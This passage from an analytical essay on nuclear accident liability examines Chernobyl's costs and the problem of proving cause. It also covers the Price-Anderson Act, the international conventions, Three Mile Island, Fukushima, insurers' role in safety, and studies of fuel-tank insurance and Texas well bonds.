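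A group of experts convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in 2000 that "there is no single correct cost to be estimated" for a nuclear accident. But a 1990 Soviet estimate for 1986–2000 came to $230–300 billion without medical care and benefits, so an estimate can reach hundreds of billions without counting welfare payments. A total that large does depend on how one values land and electricity, and those values are the least documented.

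### What a court could have awarded

Liability makes an injurer careful only about losses it expects to pay for. Social cost includes everyone's losses, but a court awards only what a particular claimant lost, can prove, and has a legal right to recover. Nobody could sue for the cost of Ukraine's moratorium. Many courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as those of an undamaged hotel whose guests stay away.

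The entries in the Belarusian account that most resemble legal damages are direct and indirect losses ($29.6 billion), resettlement ($5 billion), health ($1.9 billion) and treatment of contaminated land ($12.85 billion). They come to roughly $50 billion, about a fifth of the total. But the national accounts seem to include very little for lives lost. At the $9 million per life that American nuclear regulators use, 4,000 deaths would cost $36 billion.

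Owners of contaminated land would have had the easiest claims, because instruments can measure caesium in the soil. Families of people who died of cancer would have had a much harder time. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a joint news release, presented the findings of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The Forum projected up to 4,000 radiation deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, who were emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas. About 3,940 of these deaths would be from cancer and leukaemia.

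About a quarter of those 600,000 people, or 150,000, would die of cancer anyway. The accident therefore adds 3,940 deaths to 150,000, and doctors generally cannot tell which are which. The chance that the accident caused any one of them is

3,940 ÷ (150,000 + 3,940) ≈ 2.6%

If a court asks whether the accident more likely than not caused a death, the family must show a chance above 50%. With only these averages as evidence, all 154,000 families would lose, and the operator would pay nothing for 3,940 deaths. The chance is only about 4% even among the emergency workers of 1986–87, who received higher doses. To win, a claimant would need evidence that the radiation had at least doubled the risk of the particular cancer, which may be possible for some leukaemias among the most heavily exposed workers.

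The true death toll could be several times the Forum's figure without any more families being able to prove their case, because the higher estimates mostly cover more people. Imanaka and Kawano list a projection of 9,000 cancer deaths among 7.4 million people in the three countries, and another of 16,000 among 570 million people across Europe. If a quarter of each population dies of cancer anyway, the chance that the accident caused a given cancer death is about 0.5% in the three countries and about one in 9,000 across Europe. Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths covers the whole world. Imanaka and Kawano think 20,000 to 60,000 is reasonable.

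Multiplying damages to make up for the cases that fail, as Shavell suggests, does not work here because no case would succeed. A court could instead pay every family in proportion to the probability that the accident caused the death. If a death were worth $1 million in damages, each of the 154,000 families would receive about $26,000, and the operator would pay $3.9 billion, the same amount it would owe if everyone knew which 3,940 deaths it had caused. That would give the operator the right incentive, but about 97% of the money would go to families of people who would have died of cancer anyway. The cost of handling each claim could also use up much of the $26,000 award.

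Thyroid cancer in children was much easier to attribute to the accident. Belarus had about one case a year before the accident and 95 in 1995. If about one case would still have occurred that year without the accident, the chance that the accident caused any given case was about 99%. More screening also finds more cases, but it would have to account for almost half of the 95 before that chance fell below 50%. The evidence that the accident caused a given case gets weaker as the exposed children grow older, because thyroid cancer from other causes becomes more common with age.

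These cancers stood out because the disease is normally so rare and because the thyroid collects radioactive iodine, which children took in from contaminated milk. *Clinical Experiences with Radiation Induced Thyroid Cancer after Chernobyl* gives average thyroid doses of 0.6–3.1 gray for young children from the worst-affected places and 0.2–0.7 gray for adults. The authorities did not offer people iodine tablets, which block the uptake, or stop children from drinking the milk. So the injuries that victims could most easily have proved were also some of the cheapest to prevent, even after the reactor had exploded.

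By the early 2000s, about 4,000 people had developed thyroid cancer because of the accident, and at least nine children had died of it. If a court had awarded each patient $500,000, the total would have been $2 billion, less than 1% of what Belarus alone claims to have lost.

### Who paid

The Soviet state paid first. OSW reports that the Union's central budget provided about $17 billion between 1986 and 1991, and Soviet Ukraine's budget about $6 billion. The state insurance company paid individuals and farms some of the early compensation for lost crops, animals and belongings. These payments did not come from liability insurance and did not depend on how anyone ran a reactor.

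When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, the costs passed to countries that had neither designed the reactor nor decided how to run it. Belarus spent 22.3% of its national budget on the aftermath in 1991 and 6.1% in 2002. Both Belarus and Ukraine introduced a special Chernobyl tax. Ukraine's spending shifted steadily from repairing damage to supporting people, with social assistance rising from 39% of the total in 1992 to 87% in 2000. OSW reports that Ukraine pays only part of the benefits its laws promise, because paying them in full would take more than a tenth of all public spending.

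*The Psychological Long-Term Effects of the Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster*, by Danzer, Danzer and Fichtl (2016), puts Ukraine's spending on the disaster at 5–7% of GDP a year. The Chernobyl Forum gives the same percentages, but apparently as a share of government spending. That fits better, because recorded spending from 1992 to 2000 averaged about $0.6 billion a year, a little over 1% of Ukraine's national product in 1997.

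Recorded spending by the Soviet Union to 1991, Belarus to 2003, Ukraine to 2000 and Russia to 1998 totals about $45 billion, or about $60 billion with Samet and Seo's higher conversion of the Soviet figures ($37.8 billion instead of $23 billion). These totals leave out later years and include some transfers, so they are not an estimate of the damage. But they suggest that if the disaster cost hundreds of billions, the people who lost their health, work or homes bore most of that cost without compensation.

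Other governments compensated their own farmers. Samet and Seo cite payments of $100 million in West Germany, $70 million in Austria, and $10 million each in Hungary and Britain, while a later source puts Germany's payments at $300 million. Norway spent $70 million over ten years, mostly to keep contaminated sheep and reindeer meat off the market.

Foreign donors also paid for most of the new steel shelter over the reactor, part of a programme that cost an estimated $2–3 billion. A Russian drone damaged the shelter in February 2025. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which manages the donors' fund, expects repairs to cost at least €500 million (EBRD, *Making Chornobyl safe*). Donors pledged €303 million at a conference in Paris in November (EBRD, 2026). The repairs are a cost of the war, but the shelter was needed only because of the 1986 accident.

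### Why claims against the Soviet Union failed

The Soviet Union is not known to have paid any foreign victim of Chernobyl, though many people considered seeking compensation. Malone reports that the West German government demanded compensation, the European Parliament called for payments to farmers, and the state of Oregon announced that it would bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests. An Italian farmer sued for $730.

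Lawyers disagreed about whether the Soviet Union owed anything in principle. Malone thought it was certainly responsible under international law. She relied mainly on a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes had damaged forests in the United States. A tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. In the Corfu Channel case in 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. That ruling looked relevant because Moscow had said nothing about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days. But a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* said that states had not been held responsible for cross-border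 pollution except under specific treaties.

The Soviet Union had not joined any treaty that made it liable for nuclear damage abroad. It had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so no other state could sue it there without its consent. The Trail case had reached a tribunal only because Canada and the United States had agreed to set one up. Malone considered enforcement "virtually impossible".

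A treaty did make a difference when a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Both countries had signed a convention on damage by space objects, and in 1980 the Soviet Union paid Canada $3 million, half of what Canada had asked for. Chernobyl did far more damage, but the Soviet Union paid the victims nothing.

Individuals could try their own courts instead. In the Austrian *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), a resident of Austria sought damages for injury to health. Austrian courts' jurisdiction over an accident abroad could depend on whether the Soviet Union owned property in Austria that a court could seize, and its embassy and cultural institute might be immune. The court also had to consider whether the claimant could reasonably have sued in the Soviet Union. The claimant would face the problem of proving that the fallout had caused the illness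 only after the court had settled these questions.

Governments had their own reasons not to press hard for compensation. Britain's agriculture minister considered a claim but worried that it would set a precedent for Scandinavian countries to sue Britain over acid rain. The United States had stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction the previous October. A government that expects to cause cross-border pollution stands to lose from a rule that polluters pay.

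### Could liability have made the reactor safer?

Experts had pointed out the flaws in the reactor design before 1986, but the Soviet authorities did not fix them. After the explosion, the authorities told an international conference that the main cause was an extraordinary series of rule violations by the operators. The specialists there, including Western ones, accepted this. A Soviet parliamentary committee concluded only in 1991 that the main cause was the design, and that the authorities who had known about the defects and not acted were responsible. A court applying negligence in 1987 would probably have blamed the wrong people, a mistake that strict liability would have avoided.

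Even with a right to sue, victims would have needed to know that they had been harmed. The Soviet Union published no map of the contamination until the spring of 1989, and some badly affected places were 300 to 600 kilometres from the plant. Official reports said that nobody evacuated from around the plant had radiation sickness. But the Communist Party's secret records, which came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, described many cases among local people, including infants.

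Liability may not have been able to work in the Soviet Union, because the state ran the reactor, regulated it and would have paid the damages. An award against the plant would have moved money from one part of the public budget to another, and no judge could have made the government pay more than it wanted to. The state also collapsed before most of the cancers could appear, leaving nobody to sue.

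A more troubling version of this argument concerns ability to pay. Some economic models assume an injurer who can pay for all the harm, and the Soviet state came closer to this than most firms could. It lost the reactor, and it expected, or should have expected, to pay for the clean-up and look after the victims, at least those inside its borders. It still took too little care. The officials who left the reactor design unchanged would not have paid for an accident themselves, and admitting the problem would have hurt them immediately. Even after the disaster, Chernobyl's three surviving reactors went on producing electricity until 1991, 1996 and 2000, and the last one closed only under strong international pressure.

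A defender of insurance could reply that this is why an outsider should have had its own money at stake. They could argue that a private insurer would have refused to cover such a reactor because it had no containment structure, most other countries had abandoned its type of design, and a British graphite reactor had caught fire in 1957. Suppose an insurer had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year for each reactor and expected courts to award $50 billion. The fair premium would have been $50 million a year for one reactor and $850 million for the 17 of this type operating in the Soviet Union. That bill would have given the government a reason to find out how much it would cost to fix the control rods.

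This is conjecture, since there is no known record of an insurer assessing one of these reactors before 1986. It may also credit insurers with too much insight. Western nuclear specialists accepted the Soviet account four months after the explosion, so an underwriter might have accepted Soviet assurances before it. A cautious insurer could have turned down any customer that would not reveal its reactor's design, but only if it was willing to lose the business. No insurer could have held $50 billion to pay for a single accident, and even Western reactors carried private cover for only a small fraction of that.

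Private companies can also hide accidents. Imanaka and Kawano describe an uncontrolled nuclear reaction in 1999 at a reactor owned by Japan's Hokuriku Electric Power Company, which concealed it for eight years. Half a year after that incident, a similar accident at a Japanese uranium plant killed two workers, and Imanaka and Kawano think prompt disclosure might have prevented it. A firm that expects a lawsuit or a higher premium after an incident has an extra reason to hide it, unless the insurer or a regulator can find out another way.

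The reply also leaves out that the Soviet government could have run the reactor without insurance, as it in fact did. For an insurer's refusal to matter, the law would have had to forbid uninsured reactors, and the government would have had to obey that law even though doing so reduced its own electricity supply. A government willing to do that could instead have given an independent safety inspector the power to shut the plant down.

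## How liability law has worked for nuclear power since 1957

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American power companies to carry liability insurance for their reactors and limited how much they could owe after an accident. Most other countries with reactors have since passed similar laws, so nuclear power is probably the longest test of mandatory insurance for a technology that could do more damage than its owners can pay for.

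### A pool of insurers, then the taxpayer

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but they could not buy enough liability insurance. Insurers had very few reactors across which to spread the cost of an accident, and no past accidents from which to estimate the odds. Car insurers, by contrast, collect premiums from many drivers and can predict next year's claims from last year's. A single nuclear accident could also have ruined any one insurer.

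The insurers responded by forming a pool, in which each company takes a fixed share of every policy and cannot lose more than that share. The pool offered $60 million of cover when no other American industry had obtained more than $15 million, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

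Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that this was not enough and that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 set the limit at $560 million per accident. The reactor's owner had to buy the $60 million policy, the government promised the next $500 million (89% of the total), and nobody owed anything beyond that.

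The Act also channels the cost of an accident to the operator. The operator's insurance covers everyone who might be liable, including the firm that designed the reactor, so a supplier can lose a lawsuit without paying. A 1966 amendment makes operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which amounts to strict liability. Victims still have to prove that the radiation caused their injury, which most families of Chernobyl's cancer victims would have been unable to do.

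In 1975 Congress began to shift the government's share of accident costs from taxpayers to reactor owners. If damage from an accident exceeded the failed reactor's insurance coverage, every owner of a large reactor would afterwards pay a share of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these promises came to $400 million. The basic policy had grown to $160 million, so the two together covered the full $560 million limit, and the government's promise to pay for accidents at large reactors lapsed. Congress has since raised the maximum payment per reactor several times, and the limit has risen with it.

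### What the Act would pay today

The money for an accident at a large American reactor would now come from three places, in this order:

1. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, pays up to $500 million under the policy for that site.
2. The owners of all 95 participating reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge could raise this slightly.
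3. Congress decides whether to pay more. The Act sets out a procedure for this but does not name a source of money.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total from the first two layers of coverage at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. Either total is a little over 2% of the $700 billion that Chernobyl may have cost. Most of the money would also arrive slowly, because owners have to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

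The law firm Morgan Lewis (2021) reported that in 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Act by ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because those already covered keep their protection for as long as they run.

Some of the new designs produce less than 100 megawatts, and the liability limit for reactors that small is still the $560 million set in 1957. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $5 billion in 2019. Owners of these reactors need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays the rest up to the limit. Taxpayers therefore provide most of the promised cover for the least familiar reactors, as they did for all reactors in 1957.

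### The international conventions

European governments faced a further problem, because fallout from many of their reactors could easily cross a border. Western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and a second treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1963, was open to countries elsewhere. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide by the industry's World Nuclear Association, describes the rules that the two have in common:

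- The operator is strictly liable, except for damage from war or insurrection.
- Channelling puts all legal liability on the operator. Victims cannot sue a supplier at all, whereas in the United States they can sue it but the operator's cover pays.
- The operator must hold insurance or other security up to the amount of its liability.
- Countries may cap that liability. Under the original Paris Convention they had to.
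- Victims generally lose their rights if they do not sue within ten years.
- Only courts in the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and they must treat foreign victims like local ones.

The first liability caps were low. The Paris Convention allowed a cap of at most 15 million special drawing rights, an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund (about $21 million at 2026 rates). The Vienna Convention let a country set its cap as low as $5 million. The ten-year limit on claims would also have excluded many of Chernobyl's victims, who would have had to sue by April 1996, before most of the cancers could have appeared.

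Channelling liability to the operator saves victims from working out which of several firms was at fault, and it saves insurers from holding money against the same accident under several policies. But it also frees the reactor's designer from liability, and the design was the main cause of the Chernobyl accident. The World Nuclear Association replies that an operator takes part in building its plant for four or five years and so knows what it is buying. This is a fair point about an experienced utility with a lot to lose, but it is weaker if a low cap on liability gives the operator little reason to insist on a safer design.

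India passed a different kind of law in 2010 that gave operators a right to recover money from suppliers. It repealed that law in December 2025, and operators can now recover only if their contract allows it or the supplier meant to cause damage.

Governments began to revise the treaties after Chernobyl. A 1988 protocol linked the two conventions, so that victims in a country that had joined one could claim for an accident in a country that had joined the other. A 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention raised its minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (about $420 million), extended coverage to environmental damage, and gave injured people longer to sue. A 2004 revision of the Paris Convention raised the operator's share to €700 million, with another €800 million from governments, and allowed countries to impose unlimited liability.

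These reforms took effect slowly. The new Paris amounts came into force in January 2022, almost 36 years after Chernobyl, and only 17 countries had joined the revised Vienna Convention by April 2026. China, which is building reactors faster than any other country, belongs to no convention, and its operators are liable for only about €44 million. Even the €1.5 billion available under the Paris system is less than 1% of $700 billion.

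### Three Mile Island

The largest American test of the system came on 28 March 1979, when part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material. Insurance adjusters soon gave money to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The pool also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

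The pool paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million policy. Of this, $42 million went to compensation and $29 million to expenses such as legal fees. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The payments were fast and generous compared with what most Chernobyl victims received, but the accident did little harm outside the plant.

Cleaning up the reactor took 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the pool paid. Damage to the plant therefore gave its owner a much stronger financial reason to prevent a meltdown than liability did. No American accident, including this one, has cost the public more than the basic policy covers, so nobody knows whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay billions of dollars for someone else's mistake without resisting.

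### Fukushima

An earthquake on 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. As written, Japan's liability law was close to what the economic models recommend. TEPCO was strictly liable for the damage, without a cap, and had to hold ¥120 billion of cover per site. The law let the government excuse an operator after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", but TEPCO has had to pay.

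By late 2025 the evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion (about $76 billion at that year's exchange rate). The compulsory cover was about 1% of this. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage at over $200 billion. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service calculates the American liability limit for an accident at three reactors on one site at $47.8 billion.

The World Nuclear Association blames much of the bill on the Japanese government, which kept people away from places with little contamination and required generous compensation. The association has an interest in this argument because it represents companies that would have to pay such bills. Still, an insurer can hardly set an accurate premium if the size of the loss depends on what a government decides after the accident.

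TEPCO could not pay by itself, so the government created a fund to pay the victims quickly. The fund takes contributions from all of Japan's nuclear utilities and can draw on up to ¥13.5 trillion in government bonds. TEPCO is supposed to repay the money, but Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that this could take up to 42 years and that annual contributions had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion. Japan's pool of private insurers announced in August 2011 that it would not renew TEPCO's policy, and the company had to deposit ¥120 billion of its own money the following January.

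TEPCO had some warning from a 2002 government earthquake assessment, which pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). TEPCO's management did not take countermeasures, and the 2011 tsunami was about that high.

Forty-eight shareholders sued the company's former leaders, arguing that they could have prevented the meltdowns. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court agreed and ordered four former executives to pay ¥13.32 trillion, or $97 billion at the time (Fortune, 2022). The four could not pay that much, but even a tiny part of it would have ruined them, so the ruling was a serious threat to managers elsewhere.

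The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025, less than three years after it was made, because it found that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami. The court said the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (quoted in MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal. A Japanese court also acquitted three former executives in the only criminal case, and an appeal court upheld the verdict (The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*).

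Fukushima victims also sued the state, but Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable. In January 2026 it dismissed appeals in nine more class actions, leaving only TEPCO liable (Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*). That August, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum. Their leader called it "far from enough" but said they could not endure any more exhaustion (nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026)).

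### Did unlimited liability make TEPCO careful?

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. But we cannot tell from one accident how many others the law prevented, and comparing Fukushima with Three Mile Island does not help much. The American operator's liability was capped and the Japanese operator's was not, yet the Japanese accident was far worse, mainly because a tsunami struck the plant and the reactors released much more radiation, neither of which is much evidence about the effect of liability law.

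Fukushima illustrates how little of a company's unlimited liability may fall on the people who make its decisions. TEPCO supplied Tokyo's electricity, so its managers could reasonably have expected the government to keep it running after a disaster, as the government did. They may also have hoped that the exception for natural disasters would cover a tsunami. Although TEPCO was strictly liable, its executives were personally liable only if they had been careless.

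The High Court may have been right that the law did not require the executives to act on the 2002 assessment. But TEPCO would owe the victims the same amount whether or not the warning was urgent, so strict liability gave the company a reason to investigate even a doubtful warning. The executives had much less reason to investigate. If they sincerely believed that a large tsunami was too unlikely to matter, a larger legal threat might not have changed their minds. An insurer with its own view of the risk might have persuaded them, but insurers had too little money at stake to give tsunamis much thought.

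Unlimited liability did not prevent the 1999 accident at a Japanese uranium plant, but it worked as compensation afterward. The insurance covered only ¥1 billion, and the parent company, Sumitomo, paid the remaining ¥13 billion or so. A cap at the insured amount would have left most of that loss with the victims or the state.

Shareholders, who lose money when a company has to pay damages, could in principle force managers to be more careful. Some shareholders of Hokuriku Electric, which hid its 1999 reactor accident for eight years, asked a court to stop the company restarting two reactors because a major accident could do it irreparable damage. The court refused in 2026. According to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*, the judge said managers would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors after experts had examined their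 safety. The ruling makes the regulator's review a strong defence for managers, even though the company would still owe full damages if the review turned out to be wrong.

Fukushima does not seem to have made every Japanese nuclear operator honest about earthquakes. Two top executives of one operator resigned in September 2026 amid a scandal over tampered earthquake data (Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026)).

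### What nuclear insurers do for safety

American Nuclear Insurers sets each reactor's premium according to its type, size, location, containment and operating record. It compares the operating record with those of all the other reactors it insures, then adds a charge or gives a credit. This is risk-based pricing, but size and location usually affect the premium most. These mainly determine how much damage an accident would do, and careful operators can do little to change them.

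The premiums are also too small for a discount to pay for major safety improvements. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, according to the NRC. If a perfect record halved that, the operator would save about $550,000 a year, which might pay for a few more engineers but not for rebuilding a sea wall. The shared payments for damage above $500 million do not depend on how safe each reactor is. In 2019 the pool charged owners the same $30,000 a year for every reactor to administer these payments and to cover owners who might default.

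A refund scheme gives operators a financial interest in each other's claims. The pool sets aside about three-quarters of each premium for ten years and then returns part of it, in an amount that depends on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of what it had set aside in 2008. But the incentive for any one operator is weak. If a $10 million claim reduced refunds equally across the 58 power plant sites that the pool insured in 2019, each site would lose about $170,000.

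After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to take new safety measures, but the American insurance pool did not change its premiums, although one insurer left the pool. The pool may have judged that a tsunami in Japan had little bearing on the risk at American reactors, or it may have had no good way to work out how much one foreign accident should change premiums. Arceneaux and colleagues, whose chapter on insurance came largely from the pool, accept that premiums rest mostly on underwriters' judgment because there have been so few losses.

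The insurance pool's inspections probably matter more than the price of its cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives operators its recommendations. Ordinary insurers often hold back from this work because competitors can copy their advice or win over customers who resent it. The pool avoids both problems because it has no competitor in liability cover and its customers must be insured.

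Operators also monitor one another. They jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures the plants themselves for up to $2.75 billion per site, more than five times the basic liability policy. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result. Most managers would fear dismissal more than a higher premium.

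The operators have two good reasons to be so strict with each other. Under liability law, each could have to pay $158 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant. A bad accident would also turn the public against all of them, with or without liability law.

It is hard to tell how much safety the insurers have added, because they have never worked without a regulator. Every large American reactor has both the pool's insurance and the NRC's inspectors, so there are no uninsured reactors to compare them with. The pool also uses each reactor's regulatory record to set that reactor's premium. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons INPO succeeded.

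The US government pays all the liability of the contractors who run Department of Energy facilities, and relies on fines and criminal penalties to keep them careful. Much of the contractors' work is quite different from running a power station, so a difference in accident rates between these facilities and commercial nuclear plants would be difficult to interpret.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap on liability a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy by comparing the premium for full cover with the premium for the cover that owners must have, using risk figures from two government studies and a cap of $10 billion. According to the World Nuclear Association, the office found that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new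 reactor.

Some insurers have suggested that they could provide another $10–15 billion of cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner would pay $8–16 million annually. That would still leave almost all of a $700 billion accident uncovered.

A third way is to estimate the harm above the cap directly. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. With 94 reactors, that is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year. The estimate then depends on what share of these accidents would be disasters and how much a disaster would cost.

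| Method | Subsidy per reactor per year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, if power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | Under $8 million | Under 0.1 cents |
| Insurers' price for another $10–15 billion of cover | $8–16 million | 0.1–0.2 cents |
| Expected harm above the cap, if one core-damage accident in ten costs $200 billion | $1 million | 0.01 cents |
| Expected harm above the cap, if every core-damage accident costs $700 billion | $36 million | 0.46 cents |

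The figure in the last row is surely too high, since the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the core but did little harm to the public. But the official odds could also be wrong. Insurers charge about a thousandth of the cover each year, many times what odds of 1 in 19,000 would justify. Some of the difference pays for keeping billions of dollars available, and some is a margin for not knowing the risk. The insurers may also have doubted the official figures.

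The industry still considers the cap a condition for building any new American reactor, which is odd if the subsidy is really so small. A tiny chance of bankruptcy could plausibly frighten off investors even if it costs little on average, particularly if nobody will sell them enough insurance. But Japan built dozens of reactors under unlimited liability, so either a cap is less necessary than the American industry claims, or Japanese companies were already counting on a government rescue.

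### Does a cap make operators less careful?

Trout replies to the worry about moral hazard by arguing that bankruptcy limits every firm's liability anyway. He argues that mandatory insurance, combined with a cap well above what a firm could pay, is better than unlimited liability that the firm couldn't pay. He is right about the money available to victims, but he overlooks how little of it comes from the owner of the failed reactor.

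Suppose a company has one reactor and $10 billion in assets, and the reactor causes $100 billion of harm. With no cap on liability and the same $500 million policy, the victims would receive $10.5 billion and the company would lose everything. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the victims would receive $15.5 billion, but the company would pay only $158 million of it, less than 2% of what it would otherwise lose. It would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, though NEIL would pay for part of the cleanup. In this example, the Act compensates victims better than uncapped liability would, but gives the company much less reason to prevent an accident.

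Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make firms more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their activity. He offers no measurements to support this. Scaling back may be the right result if the technology earns too little to cover its expected harm.

The strongest argument for the American system is that reactor owners have pressed careless operators to improve, because an accident at another company's plant could cost each owner $158 million per reactor. They would have the same reason to do so if the costs were still pooled but the owner of the failed reactor had to pay much more than the others.

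## Statistical and laboratory studies of whether liability makes firms safer

Economists have no uninsured reactors to study, so they have compared firms in less dangerous industries, where a new law or court ruling changed what some firms had to pay for accidents but not what similar firms had to pay. These studies mostly cover leaks, spills and abandoned wells, which happen often enough to analyze statistically.

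### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and leak into the groundwater. In the late 1980s the US government began to require tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that paid for most of the clean-up out of fuel taxes. These funds charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 a year per tank, so owners who replaced a rusty tank did not pay a lower fee.

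By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after that change.

Private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At that insurer's prices, an owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next, at an added cost of about $2,700, mostly in interest. Replacing tanks a year early therefore began to save money at about that age.

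| Leaks per year per 100 facilities | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from July 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against rust or close them by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra decline amounted to more than 3,000 leaks prevented over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

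That number depends on what would have happened in Michigan without the switch. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect for a change in who sells the insurance.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations reduced their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois kept almost all of theirs. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The stations Michigan lost had leaked more, although it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

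The study's main weakness is that only one state switched. The paper's margins of error account for mistakes in the leak records, but not for other changes in Michigan in the same years that might have affected leaks. Owners might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before taking over a station.

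Tank owners had cover under both systems, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether liability itself makes anyone careful. It is good evidence that risk-based pricing does, but weaker evidence that private insurance is needed, because the state funds were lax in other ways. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that states often paid for clean-ups even when the owner had broken the technical rules, since refusing would have left the fuel in the ground. A public fund that charged by risk and enforced its rules might have done as well as the insurers.

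### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas oil and gas producers are closer to the judgment-proof firms of the economic models. Many were too small to pay for serious pollution, or even to plug their wells when the oil ran out. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas began requiring them to have financial backing. Of the 8,235 producers in his data, four-fifths took in less than about $1 million a year, and a fifth took in less than $27,000.

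A 2001 law required every producer to have a bond, a private company's guarantee to cover environmental costs that the producer leaves unpaid. The bond's price depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Unlike an ordinary insurer, the guarantor can normally reclaim what it pays from the producer. This limits moral hazard because the producer's own money stays at risk.

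From March 2002, producers had to comply with the bond requirement when they renewed their annual licence. The state assigned renewal months and producers could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet.

About 10% of producers left the industry in a normal year. The bond requirement raised that by five or six percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from small firms. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before, while the exit rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5%.

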